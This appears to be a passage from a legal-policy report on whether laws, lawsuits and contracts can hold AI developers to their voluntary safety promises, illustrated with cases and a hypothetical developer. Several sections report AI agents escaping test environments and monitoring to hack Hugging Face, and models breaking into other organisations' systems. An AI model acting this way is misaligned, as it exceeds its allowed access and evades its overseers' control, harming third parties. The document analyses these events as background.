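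A Senate draft that emerged in September would go much further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This would be a rule about content of the kind that California and New York abandoned. The incident at Hugging Face seems to have made such a power easier to propose, though the bill is still only a draft. By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

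Companies have a reasonable argument for one national rule, because a model released in California is also available in Ohio, and fifty different laws would be expensive to follow. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for federal regulation on the day the Midas Project's second accusation became news. If Congress overrode SB 53 with a stricter standard, the public would lose little, but banning state laws without replacing them would leave only the companies' promises and whatever general law could do to hold companies to them.

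SB 53 lets California designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if it is at least as strict as the state's own rules. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document breaks California law if it then fails to do so. The state could therefore give legal force to federal guidance that had none. The 2026 White House accord wouldn't qualify, because its published terms set no standard for reporting incidents to a government.

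Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and surveys that Uuk cites suggest that voters' concerns about AI and data centres were part of the reason. The new Congress may be less willing to override state laws without a substantial replacement. But Trump can veto its bills, so the impasse could continue with the two sides' positions reversed.

### Courts and election deepfakes

Lawmakers acted faster on election deepfakes than on frontier models. After Elon Musk shared a video with a fake Kamala Harris voice in July 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom promised to make such manipulation illegal. That September he signed AB 2839, which banned people from knowingly spreading certain deceptive election content, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label it. More than half of American states now have some law on political deepfakes.

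Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris video, sued, and in October 2024 federal judate John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects even false political speech in many circumstances. A state that restricts speech because of its content usually must show that the restriction is necessary and that no milder one would work. Mendez called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". It exempted parody only if it was labelled, and the required label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

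In August 2025 Mendez ruled against both laws, finding that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with a federal statute protecting platforms from liability for what their users post. An early challenge to Minnesota's deepfake law failed on procedural grounds, so the outcome gives other states little reassurance.

States can still punish some deception, such as fraud and defamation, and they probably have more freedom to ban lies about when and where to vote. Laws that require AI tools to attach hidden provenance data are also easier to defend, because they don't stop anyone from publishing. But a realistic and misleading video of a candidate is often political speech that the state can't suppress before an election.

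The EU's AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. European political parties had promised such labels in their 2024 code of conduct, but mostly faced no consequences when they omitted them. The law may take time to affect the parties because national authorities will do much of the enforcement. By March, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be its contact point, according to Gao.

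The First Amendment limits governments but not companies, so X and Meta can label or remove a deceptive video even when California can't order them to. Voluntary rules are therefore the main protection in the United States against the kind of fake that the 2024 elections accord described. The accord has expired, so American voters now depend on each platform's own policy, which the platform can change in the middle of a campaign.

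## Can existing law hold a company to a promise it made freely?

The First Amendment makes it hard to ban misleading videos of candidates, but it protects companies much less when they mislead people about their own products. Laws on deception, negligence and contracts also long predate the AI industry. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes lawsuits under existing law as one of the main ways to get redress soon, because federal AI legislation is moving slowly.

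None of these laws makes breaking a promise illegal by itself. A plaintiff also has to show that the promise deceived somebody, that the company's carelessness hurt somebody, or that the promise was part of a bargain.

### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Customers can complain to the FTC, but only the FTC can sue under section 5.

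The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could limit information to their friends, even though the apps those friends used could also collect it. Facebook had also claimed to check the security of "Verified Apps", but the FTC said it hadn't. No law had required Facebook to make either statement.

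Facebook paid nothing at first, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, the company accepted an order, finalized in August 2012, that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required outside assessments every two years for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking that order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its previous year's revenue. So section 5 can make a broken promise very expensive, but Facebook paid only after the FTC accused it a second time, seven years after the order.

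The assessments didn't help much in the meantime. The accounting firm Facebook hired found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users.

The FTC has also acted against false claims about AI products. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI security scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well the scanners could tell weapons from harmless objects. A promise about how a company develops its models is a harder case, because many customers never read it. But if a developer tells banks that an outside auditor has approved its controls, and no auditor has, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case. The decision to bring such a case may be political, since the FTC's chairman helps lead the task force that agreed the 2026 deadlines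 with the companies.

### Nike's factories

Every state's attorney general can enforce a state law similar to section 5. California's Unfair Competition Law also lets private plaintiffs sue, and one of them brought *Kasky v. Nike*, the best-known American case about a company's claims that it behaves well.

In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of tolerating abuse in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike replied in press releases and letters to newspapers and universities that its suppliers treated workers properly. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued the company for false advertising. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, where the First Amendment protects even some false statements.

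In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky, four to three. It held that a company's factual claims about its own operations can be commercial speech if they are made to promote sales, and that the state may punish such speech if it is misleading. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether its statements were false.

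On this reasoning, a developer's claim that it tests every model in a secure environment would probably be commercial speech, while its chief executive's views on the future of AI would not. But a plaintiff like Kasky would find it harder to sue today, because California voters changed the law in 2004 to require private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. Those plaintiffs can win an injunction or get their money back, but they can't win damages.

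### California and Florida sue OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't have to show such a loss. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, over the Hugging Face hack, relies heavily on OpenAI's public statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it had robust monitoring and secure test environments, but left out safeguards during testing and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies. If he can prove this, he can compare OpenAI's statements with its conduct and won't need to argue about how much monitoring a careful company would do.

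*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bonta wants an injunction, the company's gains from the conduct and $2,500 per violation. The total could be large because a judge can count a great many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading statements about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a judge counted one violation for each of 200,000 Californian customers, OpenAI could owe up to $500 million. The old law on deception could cost it far more than SB 53, which has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

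OpenAI says that California has singled it out over a problem other major developers share, and that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem (Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). It may also argue that its statements about monitoring were true in general, even though the monitoring failed in July.

Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state's main deception claim is that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state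 led lawsuit against OpenAI*.

TokenFeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well* reports that Florida also accuses OpenAI of giving AI safety 1 to 2 per cent of its computing power instead of a promised 20 per cent. The wording of the promise leaves room for argument. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years, for research on controlling superintelligent AI. Its total computing power has grown enormously since, so a fifth of the 2023 amount could be a small share of the present total, and the four years don't end until July 2027. Florida would also have to persuade a court that the promise mattered to people who were choosing a chatbot.

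### Two suits by campaigners

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. LASST brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law and alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law. To show the required loss, it says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST wants a court order against further break-ins, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

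The anti-hacking law applies to somebody who "knowingly" enters a computer system without permission, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only afterwards. LASST relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). That removes one defence, but LASST may still have to show what OpenAI knew. LASST could bring much the same suit if OpenAI had never promised anything.

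In November four other non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, all the signatories of the 2026 White House accord except Nvidia. The introduction to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) largely quotes the defendants' own warnings about AI, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". The plaintiffs argue that companies that give such warnings and cannot reliably control their systems must stop endangering the public.

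This lets plaintiffs use a company's candour against it. A developer that had never mentioned any danger would have given them less to quote, although it might look worse if the danger became known some other way.

### Why investors rarely win over an ethics code

Shareholders can sue a company that misled them. In an ordinary fraud case under federal securities law, investors must show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money because of it. Courts dismiss many such cases on the first requirement because they regard general statements about values as "puffery", boasts that no sensible investor relies on.

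Hewlett-Packard published standards of business conduct, which its chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly promoted. Hurd resigned in 2010 after an investigation into his relationship with a contractor found false expense reports. The share price fell, and a union pension fund sued for securities fraud. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a federal appeals court ruled that the code was "inherently aspirational". It described how staff ought to behave, so Hurd's misconduct didn't make it false. The judges also worried that a ruling for the fund would turn every breach of an ethics code into securities fraud, even though companies are practically obliged to have one.

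*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) concerned a health insurer that had told investors it had policies and procedures for complying with Medicare rules and would keep spending significant resources on compliance. In 2016 the government barred Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious failures. Another appeals court called the statements in Cigna's code of ethics "a textbook example of puffery" and found its statements about compliance too generic to rely on, partly because they came with warnings about how complicated the rules were.

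AI safety frameworks are often more specific than these codes, so the cases don't settle how a court would treat a framework. A coal-mining lawsuit is a closer precedent. After an explosion killed 29 men at a Massey Energy mine in West Virginia in 2010, investors sued over the company's claims to put safety first and over accident rates they said it had understated. A federal judge let the case go ahead in 2012, and it settled for $265 million. Massey had supported its general claims with numbers, and investors could show the numbers were wrong.

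### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. A prospectus faces stricter rules than ordinary statements. People who buy shares issued under it can sue over an important false statement in it without proving that the company knew the statement was false. Congress also excluded initial public offerings from a rule that protects many honest but mistaken predictions.

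Anthropic therefore had good reason to be cautious, and 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages are about risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX's prospectus had only 38 such pages out of more than 250. Anthropic warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company also mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In an amendment of 10 November, Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to the four non-profits' complaint.

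The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the prospectus still played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He also noted that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. An investor who has read this can hardly claim later that Anthropic promised to slow down alone.

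Warning investors about a risk doesn't completely protect a company. Facebook warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data after Cambridge Analytica had already done so. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that presenting the danger as hypothetical could have misled investors, and the Supreme Court let that ruling stand in 2024. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems, so it would be unwise for the company to tell investors only that this could happen.

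A warning that protects a company in one lawsuit can also be used against it in another. By telling investors that its safety measures may fall behind, Anthropic makes it harder for them to claim they were misled. But someone injured by one of its models could use the same warning as evidence that Anthropic foresaw the harm.

### Negligence

Such a person would probably sue for negligence. They would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. Negligence law mainly protects people against physical injury and damage to property, so a business that has only lost money may get nothing. Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main legal check on frontier AI until there is stronger regulation. One advantage of negligence law is that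 it is general and flexible enough to apply to a new technology.

A voluntary promise can create a legal duty. The US Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse, but in *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court ruled that once the Coast Guard had chosen to run one and sailors had come to rely on it, the government could be liable for carelessly letting the light go out. Suppose Calder, the imaginary developer, promises hospitals that it will monitor its medical software for attempted misuse and warn them at once. If a hospital drops its own monitoring because of this promise, and Calder then fails to monitor properly, an injured patient would have a good argument that Calder had taken on a duty.

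Promises by several companies can also affect what counts as reasonable care. In March 1928, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather reports that kept other tugs in port. The owners pointed out that most tug companies didn't supply radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held them liable. He reasoned that an industry's usual practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available technology.

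OpenAI's complaint that other developers have had similar trouble would therefore not fully answer a negligence claim. The case can also help people who sue a company that never signed a code. If six developers hire outside auditors because of the White House accord, a plaintiff can tell a jury that such audits are practical and affordable, and ask why a seventh developer did without one. A code may raise the legal standard for companies that refused to join it, which would reduce the advantage of leaving the work to others.

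Courts disagree about how much weight to give a company's own rules. Many let the jury hear that a company broke its safety policy, but don't treat this as proof of carelessness. Virginia's courts have generally excluded such evidence, reasoning that a company shouldn't be worse off for setting itself a higher standard than the law does. Without protection of this kind, a lawyer may advise a developer to write fewer rules.

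Nobody seems to have won a negligence case over a frontier developer's broken safety promise. Tamlyn Hunt, a resident of Hawaii, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state because of an "imminent and potentially irreversible" risk, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes Hunt's claims, which include negligent design and the removal of safety measures OpenAI had once considered essential. Such claims face a serious obstacle because negligence law compensates people for injuries they have suffered and does little about a disaster that hasn't happened.

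People who have already been harmed have a better chance. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue negligence claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide, and the parties later agreed to settle. Hugging Face would be an obvious plaintiff in the hacking case, but it isn't a party to LASST's suit.

A company can't use its terms of service to avoid liability for negligence towards strangers, who never agreed to them. With customers, those terms may cap what the company has to pay, exclude some kinds of loss or send disputes to private arbitration. The company can also call its internal rules "guidelines" and give managers discretion to depart from them.

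### Putting the promise in a contract

A public pledge is usually not a contract, even if people rely on it. After the September 2001 attacks, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA, although the airline's website promised to keep such information private. Passengers sued for breach of contract. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines* (2004), a federal judge dismissed the claim, partly because broad statements of company policy don't generally create contracts.

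A large customer can make the promise enforceable by writing it into its own contract. If a bank's contract with the developer Calder requires six weeks of testing before each update, the bank can sue when Calder tests for two, without showing that the promise deceived anyone. Calder's lawyers will try to replace "six weeks" with "commercially reasonable efforts", limit damages to the fees paid, and add a clause stating that promises made outside the contract don't bind Calder. How far they succeed depends on who needs the deal more. A small business that buys access online accepts whatever terms the developer offers.

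Governments are among the few buyers large enough to insist on contract terms. The US government can also use the False Claims Act, which allows up to triple damages against a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a suit by a former cybersecurity manager, who said it had misrepresented how well it met the security requirements in its federal contracts. An AI developer that promised the government secure testing and lied about it could face a similar suit from one of its engineers.

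But the buyer chooses the terms, and safety may not be its main concern. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to require "unbiased AI principles" in their contracts for language models, and to make any company that broke them pay the cost of replacing its model. The order shows that procurement can quickly impose detailed conditions on powerful companies. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, however, the government used its buying power to demand fewer limits on how a model could be used.

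### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI has made one set of safety promises that a public official can enforce directly. It began as a charity, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. In October 2025 both agreed not to sue in return for written promises.

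The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. The foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before making important changes to these arrangements. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the Californian agreement as binding.

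Here two officials had something OpenAI badly wanted, and they used it to get promises that most codes lack. Those officials can also enforce the promises, while a ChatGPT user can't. Delaware law lets large shareholders of a company like OpenAI sue if its directors neglect its public purpose, but those shareholders also profit from fast releases.

The committee was in place when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so the arrangement didn't prevent a serious failure. It hasn't given Bonta easy access to information either. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. The two claims in his November lawsuit are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not breach of the 2025 agreement. He may have thought these claims easier to prove, or wanted the penalties they carry.

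### One promise in two versions

Suppose Calder has sold shares to the public and is deciding what to say about testing on its website. Its communications team suggests, "We are committed to testing our models rigorously before release." An engineer suggests, "We test every new model for at least six weeks before release." A year later, Calder tests a model for only two weeks. A former employee reveals this, and the share price falls from $100 to $94.

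| What a court would ask | "Committed to testing rigorously" | "At least six weeks" |
|---|---|---|
| Was the statement false? | Hard to show, because two weeks of hard work might be rigorous | Yes, once Calder released the model |
| Would it mislead a reasonable customer? | Only if Calder's other publicity suggested longer tests | Yes |
| Would it affect a customer's choice? | Probably not | Probably for a hospital, less clearly for somebody who wants recipes |
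| Could investors rely on it? | Probably not, after the Hewlett-Packard and Cigna cases | Yes, if testing was important to Calder's business |
| Did Calder know it was false? | The case would probably end before this question | The release schedule would be good evidence |

The FTC or a state would have a weak case over the vague version and investors would have almost none, but all of them could have a strong case over the precise version. If investors had bought 50 million shares while the statement was misleading, and could show that the truth about the tests caused the whole $6 fall, they could claim up to $300 million.

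A lawyer might suggest a third wording: "We currently aim to test for about six weeks, but may change this as we learn more." This sounds almost as reassuring as the engineer's version, but it describes Calder's present intentions, so a plaintiff would have to show that Calder had no such aim when it published the sentence or had already abandoned it. Calder would still be taking a risk if it published the sentence and then quietly made two weeks its normal practice.

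### The reward for vagueness

Suppose Calder thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a race with a rival will make it cut the tests short, and a 50 per cent chance that outsiders would then find out. With $300 million at stake in lawsuits, the precise sentence has an expected legal cost of $15 million, while the vague one costs almost nothing. Unless the precise sentence brings in at least $15 million more business, Calder will choose the vague one, even if it intends to run the tests.

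Some companies would still make precise promises. A more reliable developer with only a 1 per cent chance of cutting its tests would face an expected cost of $1.5 million. If the precise sentence attracts $5 million of extra business from cautious customers, the reliable developer gains by publishing it and Calder doesn't. Customers could then take precise wording as a sign of reliability. But this works only if breaches are likely to be discovered. If the chance of discovery were 5 per cent instead of 50, Calder's expected cost would also fall to $1.5 million, and it could profitably copy its rival's sentence.

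A company may also respond to legal risk by saying nothing. After losing in the California Supreme Court, Nike decided not to publish its next report on corporate responsibility, which deprived its critics of information they had been asking for. SB 53 stops the largest AI developers from going completely silent, but they can still leave out details that no law requires.

Defenders of the puffery rule can reply that if courts treated every safety goal as a guarantee, companies would stop setting goals they might miss, and investors would sue after every accident. This is a good reason to protect goals such as making AI safe for humanity. It is a much weaker reason to protect a company's account of what it has already done, because a company that tells the truth about its own records has little to fear.

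Buyers, investors and officials can therefore avoid much of the problem by asking what a company has already done. A hospital could require Calder to state in writing, with each new model, how many weeks the tests lasted, who ran them and which ones the model failed. Calder could not call those answers aspirations, and if it refused to answer, the hospital would know before buying the model.
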